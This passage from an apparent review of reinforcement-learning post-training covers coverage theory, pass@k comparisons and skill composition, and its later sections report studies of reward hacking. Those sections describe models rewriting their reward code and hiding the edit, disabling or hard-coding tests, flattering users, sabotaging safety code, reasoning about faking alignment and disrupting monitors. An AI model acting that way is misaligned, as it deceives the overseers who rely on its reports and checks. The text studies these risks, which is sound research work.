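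Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, also found little carryover in a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved. Rewards raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on that problem. In the key-and-chest puzzle, all nine rules have the same structure, so success on one rule helps with the others far more than success on one physics problem typically helps with another.

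### Coverage

Theorists call a starting model's ability to produce good responses its coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by comparing the starting model π_ref with the ideal policy π*, the one that would best balance reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

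Here x is a prompt and y is a response. Suppose the ideal policy almost always gives an answer that the starting model gives once in 10,000 attempts. Then C is about 10,000, which is roughly how many attempts the starting model needs to find the answer by chance.

The paper proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm that gets its responses by sampling needs a number of samples at least proportional to C, up to a ceiling that depends on the penalty. The only exception is one that collects rewards for a large fraction of all possible responses. The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. An algorithm can find that response by searching through possible settings of the model's parameters, which takes exponentially long, or by sampling until it turns up. There are no easier prompts from which a skill could carry over, so the theorem doesn't rule out what happened in the puzzle.

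In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask how pretraining produces coverage. For a reference distribution π, such as the pretraining data, they define a model's coverage profile as the probability that a response drawn from π is at least N times less likely under the model than under π, so lower values mean better coverage. If a correct answer has a probability of 10 percent in the data and 0.1 percent under the model, it counts as poorly covered when N is 50 but not when N is 200.

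They prove that best-of-N selection does well if and only if this number is small for the policy one wants to match. Next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, but in a test on graph problems, a model's coverage could get worse late in training while its predictions were still improving on average. They write that the role of coverage in GRPO is "less well understood."

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied policy gradients directly, using a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. If the starting model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of rewards needed grows in proportion to 1/α. If it finds the correct response no more readily than random guessing would, that number can grow exponentially with the response's length. Rewarding each correct step removes this exponential growth. A response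 of 20 steps with ten options each has 10²⁰ possible sequences, but a learner that can check each step needs only about 200 tries.

But good coverage at the start may not last. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a bandit in which the starting policy picks the best response at least one time in six. REINFORCE with exact gradients still drives that response's probability close to zero, even as average reward rises, and can then take exponentially many steps to recover. Losing the rare switch in the puzzle is a milder case. A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse, because it has to be weak enough to let the policy improve. Huang and colleagues propose repeatedly replacing the reference model with the latest policy. Each stage then needs only a small improvement, so the penalty can be strong.

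In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much coverage matters for pretrained models by rewarding them only for producing a particular movie quote. They also trained copies of the models on the quote beforehand to raise its starting probability.

| Model | Unmodified, before → after RL | With the quote taught first, before → after RL |
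|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 0.31% → 0.71% | 8.0% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |

Training results depend on more than starting probability. On a competition mathematics problem, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters started at 3.9 percent, slightly above the first model's 3.5 percent on the quote, but reached only 10.2 percent when rewarded only for correct answers. With partial credit for five intermediate steps, it reached 92.2 percent. This is the pigeon trainer's method, and it worked here because the researchers already knew which steps to reward.

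### From the puzzle to ordinary language models

The threshold of about 35 successful groups is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. The puzzle's language has only 108 tokens, and the largest model had 85 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the recipe in twelve ways in another 840 runs. Counting successful groups always predicted better than counting attempts or problems, but the threshold changed. With plain gradient descent or a lower learning rate, runs needed two to three times as many successful groups. A formula fitted to the other recipes couldn't predict the threshold for lower learning rates or different model sizes, so there is no basis yet for calculating it for a model thousands of times larger.

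The researchers also tried the puzzle on OLMo-3-7B, an openly released 7-billion-parameter language model. It responded sensibly to single decisions, and the stronger its initial preference for a tool, the less readily it abandoned that tool after one failure. But it won only 60 percent of normal games, and almost all its losses came from invalid actions. It couldn't play well enough for reinforcement learning, so nobody has yet tested the count of required successes on a model with ordinary pretraining.

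## Whether training takes a language model beyond what it already samples

In the key-and-chest puzzle, the researchers knew how often the starting model would try the rare switch. Nobody knows how often a model pretrained on a vast amount of ordinary text would try a particular approach, so researchers estimate it by sampling many answers to each problem. They do this for both the starting model and the trained one, then compare which problems each can solve. Since 2025, some teams have found that training only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Others have reported that trained models found solutions the starting model never produced.

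### What pass@k measures

Both sides use pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If p is 0.001, a single attempt almost always fails, but 1,024 attempts include at least one success 64 percent of the time. To get a less noisy estimate, researchers usually draw n attempts, more than k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate how often a random selection of k of those attempts would include a correct one:

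$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A score of zero doesn't mean that p is zero. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, p could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

Training can raise average pass@k for small k while lowering it for large k. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.1 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 percent. Average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 61 percent, because the trained model usually fails the second problem in all 256 attempts.

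### More reliable answers to fewer problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. In one run, the researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics:

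| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 → pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 → pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% → 67.2% | 10.2% → 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% → 66.3% | 25.1% → 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% → 65.3% | 27.1% → 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% → 64.3% | 28.3% → 63.9% |

Given many attempts, a starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

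A model might guess the right answer to a mathematics problem if it gets hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the starting model solved 25 problems in less than 5 percent of its attempts at each. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

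Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions it could already produce, and they attribute this limit to pretraining. Almost any answer that departs from what the model learned to produce in pretraining is nonsense, so it fails and reinforcement learning makes it rarer. Loss of entropy explains only part of the limit. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the starting model's, it still solved fewer problems than the starting model when both had many attempts at each problem.

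Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a smaller case in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 on 30 mathematics problems rose by 2.1 percentage points after training. With 64 attempts at each problem, however, the model solved 20 problems before training and 19 after. Verma concluded that training sharpens a model without expanding what it can do, and canceled a planned longer run. The one-problem difference could easily be chance, and Verma accepts that a different, longer recipe might give another result.

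Verma also compared the probabilities of 2,048 tokens of mathematical text before and after training, and this comparison is more informative about where the gain in first answers comes from. The half of the tokens where the starting model was least certain accounted for 99.8 percent of the total change. Some of this follows from the softmax, since an update barely changes a probability that is already close to 1. But it also fits the idea that training mostly changes which of several available paths a model takes.

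### The argument from support

A policy's support is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero, and policy-gradient training can't reinforce a response outside it. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a softmax gives every possible response some probability, so strictly speaking no response is outside the support. The definition of support therefore doesn't prove that training can't go beyond the starting model. In practice, a correct answer has to be likely enough to turn up in a realistic number of attempts.

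Wu and colleagues therefore checked, for each problem, whether a model solved it at least once before training and at least once after. One of their main cases was ProRL, which Mingjie Liu and colleagues had presented in 2025 as evidence that prolonged training makes new problems solvable. Liu is also one of Wu's coauthors. ProRL trains a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version of GRPO. To keep the model exploring, it discards uninformative groups and periodically resets the reference model.

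With up to 8,192 attempts per problem, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model had missed, but it missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Every other trained model in the comparison also lost more problems than it gained.

Sampling noise can't explain such a lopsided result. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, it has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in a test of 1,024 attempts. Some problems would therefore switch between solved and unsolved even if training changed nothing, but about equally many would switch in each direction.

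The gains were mostly outside mathematics. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, the starting model almost never succeeded on its first attempt, while the model trained with ProRL succeeded 88 percent of the time. But with 4,096 attempts per puzzle, the starting model solved 90 percent of them. On boxnet, another type of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead even with 16,384 attempts, solving 49 percent compared with the starting model's 35 percent.

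Formatting complicates such comparisons because the starting model often wrote its answers in a form the automatic checker didn't accept. ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection and generally used the right form. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker accept more forms. The original ProRL evaluation included neither change, so some of ProRL's original gains on these puzzles may have been gains in formatting.

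The argument from support also can't explain the losses. Wu and colleagues proved that pass@k could never fall, for any k, if training adjusted each problem separately and multiplied the probability of all its correct answers by the same factor. The losses must come from something this idealized version leaves out, such as sampling luck or weights shared across problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise attributes the pattern to how training redistributes success among problems and doesn't interpret it as a fixed ceiling on ability. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the starting model must overtake any trained model with a better pass@1 as k grows, but only under extra assumptions about how training changes success rates.

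### Gains hidden by larger losses

Average pass@256 can fall even as a model learns to solve new problems, as Wu's 48 gains show. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why the losses tend to be larger than the gains. Suppose a model gets one answer right out of eight in training. If its true success rate is about one in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100 percent, and further training can't raise it. Yet most updates in ordinary training come from problems like this, and they keep concentrating probability on the solutions the model already prefers.

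In their runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the starting model had solved.

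Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. GRPO gets no learning signal from such groups, but Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so the updates could shift probability from those answers to others. On difficult benchmarks, the trained model's pass@256 was higher than the starting model's. The updates contained no information about which untried answers were right, so the method works only if correct answers are among those that gain probability.

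The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model, because one that has already learned solutions to the training questions has less left to discover. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but it mainly raised pass@1 when the model had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions.

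### A grammar in which researchers can check every step

If a trained model writes a solution that its starting version didn't, researchers can't easily tell whether the solution is new or was just rare before training. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to combine skills it already has. They used a synthetic task designed to isolate such combinations. But they started from a large pretrained model, and Abdulsalam and colleagues object that it may already have learned to combine skills during pretraining. Their own study avoids this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial language.

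The language has 20 symbols and a fixed set of rules that each expand one symbol into a short string. If b expands into dff, the model can replace b with dff, or contract dff back to b. In pretraining, the model read long chains of single expansions and contractions chosen at random. In reinforcement learning, it got a string and had to contract it step by step to a single target symbol. It received a reward of 1 if it used the right format and ended on the target, even if some of its steps broke the rules.

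The model could use at most 256 tokens per solution. At difficulty level 1, an ordinary solution with one rule per step fits within this limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, and each level after that, up to level 5, adds another step. The researchers trained on levels 1 to 3, with 60 percent of the problems at level 1, and tested on new problems from all five levels.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 10 of 16 test problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. It failed all of its more than 32,000 attempts at levels 4 and 5, so its average success rate on those problems was very probably below 0.01 percent. After GRPO training, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Part of the difference is due to the token limit, because the starting model might have solved some of these problems if it could have written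 longer answers.

The trained model got under the limit by taking shortcuts. Suppose the rules allow it to contract ae to c and bc to a. It can then go from bae to bc to a in two steps, but after training it often went from bae to a in one. It also learned to apply two separate contractions at once. The pretraining data contained neither kind of shortcut. Because the rules are known, a program could check every step and confirm that these shortcuts were valid.

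Combined contractions began to increase only after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single ones by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most of them were shortcuts the model was reusing from earlier checkpoints rather than improvising.

### Why imitation of successes stalled

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model by rejection fine-tuning, in which it imitates its own successful answers. The model improved faster than with GRPO at first but then leveled off, and the gap between the two methods was largest on the hardest problems. The model trained by rejection fine-tuning did explore many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules.

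The difference comes from the failed answers, which rejection fine-tuning throws away. Suppose a group of G answers contains n successes. If a certain kind of step occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, GRPO's push on that step is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

In a group of four answers with two successes, an invalid shortcut might appear in one success and both failures. Its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning instead trains the model to copy the whole successful answer, including the shortcut.

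With unlimited samples and very small steps, the two methods would move the weights in the same direction. The formula also leaves out how an update to one step affects others, so it explains the tendency but not every detail of the results. But it shows how failures can help a model build new procedures without indicating what the right procedure is.

What the model had learned in pretraining also mattered. When contractions were rare in the pretraining chains, GRPO never reliably produced shortcuts. The researchers then made contractions as frequent as in a more successful run, but put fewer of them in a row. This model did about as badly as the one with rare contractions. The model apparently needed practice performing several contractions in sequence before GRPO could compress them.

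### The same test with a pretrained language model

In the small model, each shortcut is a fixed string, so the model may have only memorized a list of them. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits made of gates such as "and" and "or." They replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens so the model couldn't rely on what it had read about logic. They first used examples to teach it to remove one gate at a time, then trained it with GRPO and a limit of 128 tokens.

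Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four harder levels. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut and contained no invalid steps.

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't have memorized the shortcuts as strings. Two types of shortcut that training had required worked in all 42 test circuits where they applied. A third, which reduces "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, worked in 7 of 9 circuits, although no example demonstrated it and no training problem required it. The model may still have tried it during training. It resembles the first two because in all three, part of the circuit always has the same value and can be dropped. A shortcut with a different structure, which reduces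 "(X and Y) or X" to X, appeared in none of the 11 circuits where it would have helped.

### Unsampled solutions made of sampled steps

These results conflict with those of Yue and colleagues only if a "strategy" means a complete solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the starting model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.9, each attempt has about a 35 percent chance of solving the problem.

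The model can't learn this from the ten-step problem, because only about one in 2,600 groups of 64 answers would contain a success. But it would succeed in 2.7 percent of its attempts at a three-step problem that uses the same kinds of steps, so 83 percent of groups would contain a success. Because the model uses the same weights for both problems, training on the short one can also improve its performance on the long one. In the grammar experiment, 60 percent of the training problems had ordinary solutions short enough to fit within the limit, and the trained model also solved problems from levels it had never trained on.

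In this example, the update claim holds because each update reinforces only steps that the model took. The reach claim holds for single steps but fails for complete solutions, because the model may solve the ten-step problem without having solved one like it in training. A developer who saw the starting model fail all 1,024 attempts at the ten-step problem would have learned very little about what training could produce. Testing the steps separately would have been a better guide, if the developer knew which steps to test.

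The same reasoning may explain some of ProRL's gains. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could already perform many of the operations needed for graph coloring but seldom completed all of them correctly in one answer. They present this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it.

Yue and colleagues found so little expansion partly because their 7-billion-parameter starting model could already solve 96 percent of a standard set of mathematics problems when given 256 attempts, which left few problems for training to newly solve. The grammar experiment, by contrast, included levels designed to be too hard for the starting model, and its training included shorter problems that led up to them.

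### When a model doesn't combine its skills

Having all the parts isn't always enough. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic with 11 numbers written as arbitrary symbols. The model had to find either the result of applying a list of operations to a starting number, or the starting number given the result. They first trained it on worked solutions to problems of two to five steps, which went through the operations forward, backward, or in a mixture of both. They then used GRPO to train it on problems of six to nine steps.

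| Solutions seen before GRPO | Accuracy on 6 to 9 steps, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% → 95.7% |

Within about 40 updates, the model already trained on both methods learned to work forward when the task was to find the result and backward when the task was to find the starting number. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. The other two models never learned the method they were missing, no matter how much reward they lost without it.

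The backward-only model also improved on problems that suited its method, where its accuracy rose from 38.9 to 96.0 percent. If errors at each step were independent, its per-step reliability would have risen from about 88 to 99.5 percent. Training on two- to five-step problems, which the model had already mastered, did not produce a similar gain.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested chains of problems in which each problem required the previous answer. GRPO taught the model to solve chains of three to five when the worked examples had included chains of two. Otherwise, GRPO brought no improvement, although the model could solve the problems separately. They note that this is in tension with Yuan's result. GRPO may have failed because training began with chains of three, which may have been too long for the model to solve often enough by chance.

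*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. Models often reached more than 69 percent accuracy on skills they had practiced separately, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required two of those skills together. Their training had included no such problems, so they had never been rewarded for combining the skills.

When training does include combinations of skills, models tend to handle longer combinations too. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs got 69 percent right, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on ordinary problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models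 solved games with more numbers than they had practiced on and used new arrangements of operations. They learned to combine two calculations of similar size before they learned long chains, and some of those chains remained difficult. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practicing only the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

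Most of these findings are consistent with the idea that a model can learn to solve a long problem it has never solved if it sometimes performs the steps, and if training includes shorter combinations of them on which it sometimes succeeds. In these experiments, training never clearly produced a method whose parts the model had not already learned. Krishnamurthy and colleagues write that perhaps the most important question their work leaves open is how reinforcement learning could go beyond selecting and refining existing strategies.

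## Whether reinforced reward exploits lead to exploits never reinforced

A model trained on short problems can sometimes solve a longer one it has never solved. Learning one way to cheat might similarly lead a model to cheat in others. For example, if training rewards a model for flattering its users, the model might later tamper with the code that scores it, even though tampering was never rewarded. If so, developers couldn't predict a model's exploits from a list of the ones they had accidentally rewarded.

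### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for two kinds of behavior. One is finding an unintended solution to the task as it is measured. For example, if the supervisor of the sorting robot checks only the top layer of each bin, the robot can score well by hiding its mistakes underneath. The other is interfering with the measurement itself, as the robot would if it turned the supervisor's counter forward.

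*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats tampering with the measurement, or wireheading, as a special case of reward hacking. Checking the whole bin stops the robot from hiding mistakes, but the engineer has to keep the counter out of the arm's reach to prevent tampering.

In software, the two kinds of exploit overlap, because a model that rewrites the test for its own program has both found an easy way to pass and changed how its reward is calculated. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts rewriting tests in the same category as tampering with the reward, and puts flattery and padding in another. The experiments below test whether training on exploits from one category, or on one task, leads to exploits from other categories or on other tasks.

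### From flattery to altered checklists

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). The experiment is now history as a measure of what models can do, but it addressed this question directly. The researchers trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on a series of tasks in which dishonesty paid:

1. The model earned a reward for agreeing with the user's political views.
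2. It earned a reward for giving a high rating to bad poems by a user who hoped to get into graduate school.
3. It had to report whether everything on a checklist was done before an expensive training run. Some items weren't, but it earned a reward for reporting that they were. A second version of this task differed slightly.
4. In the final test, the user asked how many training episodes had taken place. No file contained the answer, but the model could open and edit a mock copy of the code that calculated its reward. Another file checked whether anyone had changed that code.

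At each stage before the test, the model trained on its own successful runs, as in rejection fine-tuning, but it never trained on the final task. The instructions told the model that it was being trained with reinforcement learning, where to find the code, and that the grader couldn't read its private reasoning.

After the full series, the model rewrote its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14 percent. In 7 of those 45 trials, it also altered the check that would have revealed the change. A control model, trained to be helpful but not on these tasks, never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference. Retraining the first model to behave honestly on the early tasks reduced tampering but did not eliminate it.

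Turner cites a lower figure, 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is close to the number of trials in which the model also defeated the check, so Turner's figure apparently excludes most of the tampering.

### Rare, but no longer absent

On either count, tampering was very rare, and Turner takes this as support for the goal claim. The model could easily edit its reward code and had learned from several tasks that dishonesty earned reward, yet it left the code alone in more than 99.8 percent of trials, so by his definition it clearly wasn't a reward optimizer.

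For the reach claim, the increase in tampering matters more than the final rate. The control model's rate was below about 0.003 percent, with 95 percent confidence, so the training made tampering at least 40 times as likely. If a later training task rewarded tampering and the model made a group of 64 attempts at each problem, a rate of 0.14 percent would give GRPO at least one case to reinforce in about 8 percent of groups. At 0.003 percent, only about 0.2 percent of groups would contain one. Rewarding mild exploits can therefore make a severe one common enough for later training to reinforce, as in shaping.

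The model had almost certainly never tampered with reward code during training. But the checklist task had already rewarded it for writing a false entry in a file in the same folder as the training code. Tampering took a similar edit to a different file, so most of the steps were familiar.

Pretraining probably also helped, since a model that had never read about reward functions would hardly know what to change. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the control model was pretrained too.

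### A rerun with a smaller model

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using philosophical questions instead of political ones. Before training, the model never falsified a checklist or tampered with its reward in 10,240 attempts at each task.

Two of the three standard runs ended early because, after the flattery stage, the model falsified the first checklist fewer than ten times, which was too few to train on. In the third run it did so 19 times. In another example of shaping, after training on those 19 examples, the model succeeded 342 times on the second version of the checklist task, although the researchers let it write only one-fifteenth as much text.

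The model from the third run did not tamper with its reward in 1,024 test attempts. At the rate Denison and colleagues observed, that many attempts would produce 1.4 cases on average, and none about a quarter of the time, so the rerun doesn't contradict the original result.

In another version, the model had up to five attempts at each training problem. After each failure, it saw its score and wrote a reflection on how to improve. The researchers then trained it on the attempts that succeeded. In two of three runs, the trained model tampered with its reward in a few test attempts, though it wrote no reflections during the test.

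Reflection also made the untrained model falsify a checklist in 2 percent of sessions, but it never led to tampering. McKee-Reid and colleagues caution that their runs were small and varied a lot. Still, reflection clearly changed what the model sampled, so the rates from single attempts understated the range of exploits training could reinforce.

### Exploits the model already used

In other experiments, training a model on exploits in some tasks made exploits more frequent in other tasks, where the model had already used them occasionally. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own highest-scoring answers to four kinds of question with flawed scoring. On four other kinds, the model then chose the exploit 2.6 times as often on average, with increases of 1 to 19 percentage points.

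All the questions were multiple choice, so the model didn't have to invent the dishonest option. After training, the model also more often considered, in its written reasoning, what the user believed and how someone would evaluate the answer. Such reasoning could increase reward in all four training tasks, which may be why it carried over to new ones.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train models to exploit flaws in a fixed reward model. They found that training on either of two very different exploits increased the other. Training on code gaming (passing programming tests without solving the problem) raised sycophancy, measured as how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.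 The two increases are similar in percentage points, but the odds of sycophancy rose 2.5-fold and the odds of code gaming rose ninefold.

Before training, the model already gave in to users more than a third of the time and gamed about one programming problem in 24, so training on one exploit only made the other more frequent. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from rewarding exploits, because Beigi and colleagues compared the trained models only with the starting model. Isolating the effect would also require a model trained for just as long on tasks it couldn't exploit.

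### What *Countdown-Code* adds

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution and the program that tests it, and training rewards the model if the test passes. A separate calculation, not used in training, checks whether the solution is correct.

When eight models went straight into GRPO training, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. All of these solutions had passed the test, but about 190 (1.2 percent) had passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning, all but one of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B came to cheat on 96 percent of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples first, the same model hardly ever cheated.

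This fits well with the claim that policy-gradient RL reinforces only behaviors the policy samples. The examples led Qwen2.5-7B to cheat occasionally, and GRPO then reinforced the cheating. The examples also influenced how it cheated. It almost always disabled the test, whereas a smaller model that had discovered cheating without examples always changed the puzzle to one it could solve.

The researchers then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark. The models could see only some of the tests, and another language model judged which solutions were cheating. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4 percent in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41 percent after all the training, and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 3 percent after the examples to 17 percent after reinforcement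 learning.

On HumanEval the models wrote programs that returned fixed answers to the visible tests, rather than disabling the tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had generalized a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a particular technique. But two of the original models already cheated on HumanEval in 3 or 4 percent of passing solutions, so this form of cheating was not new to them, even though the puzzle training hadn't rewarded it. The measure also leaves out solutions that fail the visible tests, so if the puzzle training made a model worse at honest programming, the cheating share could rise without any increase in the number of cheating solutions.

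One result makes it more likely that the rewarded cheating itself caused much of the change. When the researchers reduced the reward for cheating on the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate on HumanEval also fell, from 38 percent to as low as 15 percent.

How far cheating spreads also depends on the starting model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on examples of 13 types of exploit and testing them on 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35 percent of the new ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent.

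Most of the gains were on exploits the models could already find when asked, though a few exploits appeared only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mainly made GPT-OSS more likely to cheat. Because the fine-tuning was supervised and used written examples, the results show what can generalize but not what a policy would find by sampling.

Ordinary reasoning training seems to have a similar effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after such training. The trained models used exploits 32 to 170 percent more often. The average increase was 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on other tasks. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had been rewarded for similar exploits in training or had generalized from honest work. Before the training, some models also lacked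 the skill to carry out the harder exploits.

### From coding exploits to wider misbehavior

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) reported a much broader change in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a pretrained model about several exploits, either in extra training documents or in its instructions, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned the exploits and began to misbehave in unrelated tests. It tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 percent of trials, and when asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' values in half of its responses.

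The coding tasks didn't reward these behaviors and offered little opportunity for most of them, so the model had probably never sampled them during reinforcement learning. These behaviors are better candidates for unsampled behavior than the sycophancy that transferred from code gaming. But the model had read about sabotage and deceit in pretraining, and the training may have brought out that knowledge.

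A further test by MacDiarmid and colleagues supports this explanation. When the training instructions told the model that exploits were acceptable, it still learned to use them, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. The model earned rewards for the same kind of cheating in both cases, so the difference must come from the instructions. Human writing tends to associate cheating with bad character, so reinforcing forbidden cheating may also strengthen other behavior the model associates with such a character, and permission to cheat would prevent this.

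Changing what a model has read about cheating may not prevent wider misbehavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward exploits as compatible with good behavior, then used GRPO on coding problems with exploitable tests. The model still misbehaved more widely despite the documents.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment with open models. The table lists several of the most misaligned runs in which instructions described the exploits, and all the runs in which models learned to use the exploits from documents alone. The overall score combines several tests, including the two shown separately.

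| Model | Source of information about exploits | Overall misalignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
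| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The results vary widely between models, tests and even two runs of the same model. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues trained models the same way with the exploits disabled. Among the runs that used documents, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B because its comparison model had also become somewhat misaligned. The documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Some of the wider misbehavior may therefore come from the documents about exploits rather than from rewards for using them.

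### Exploits found without hints

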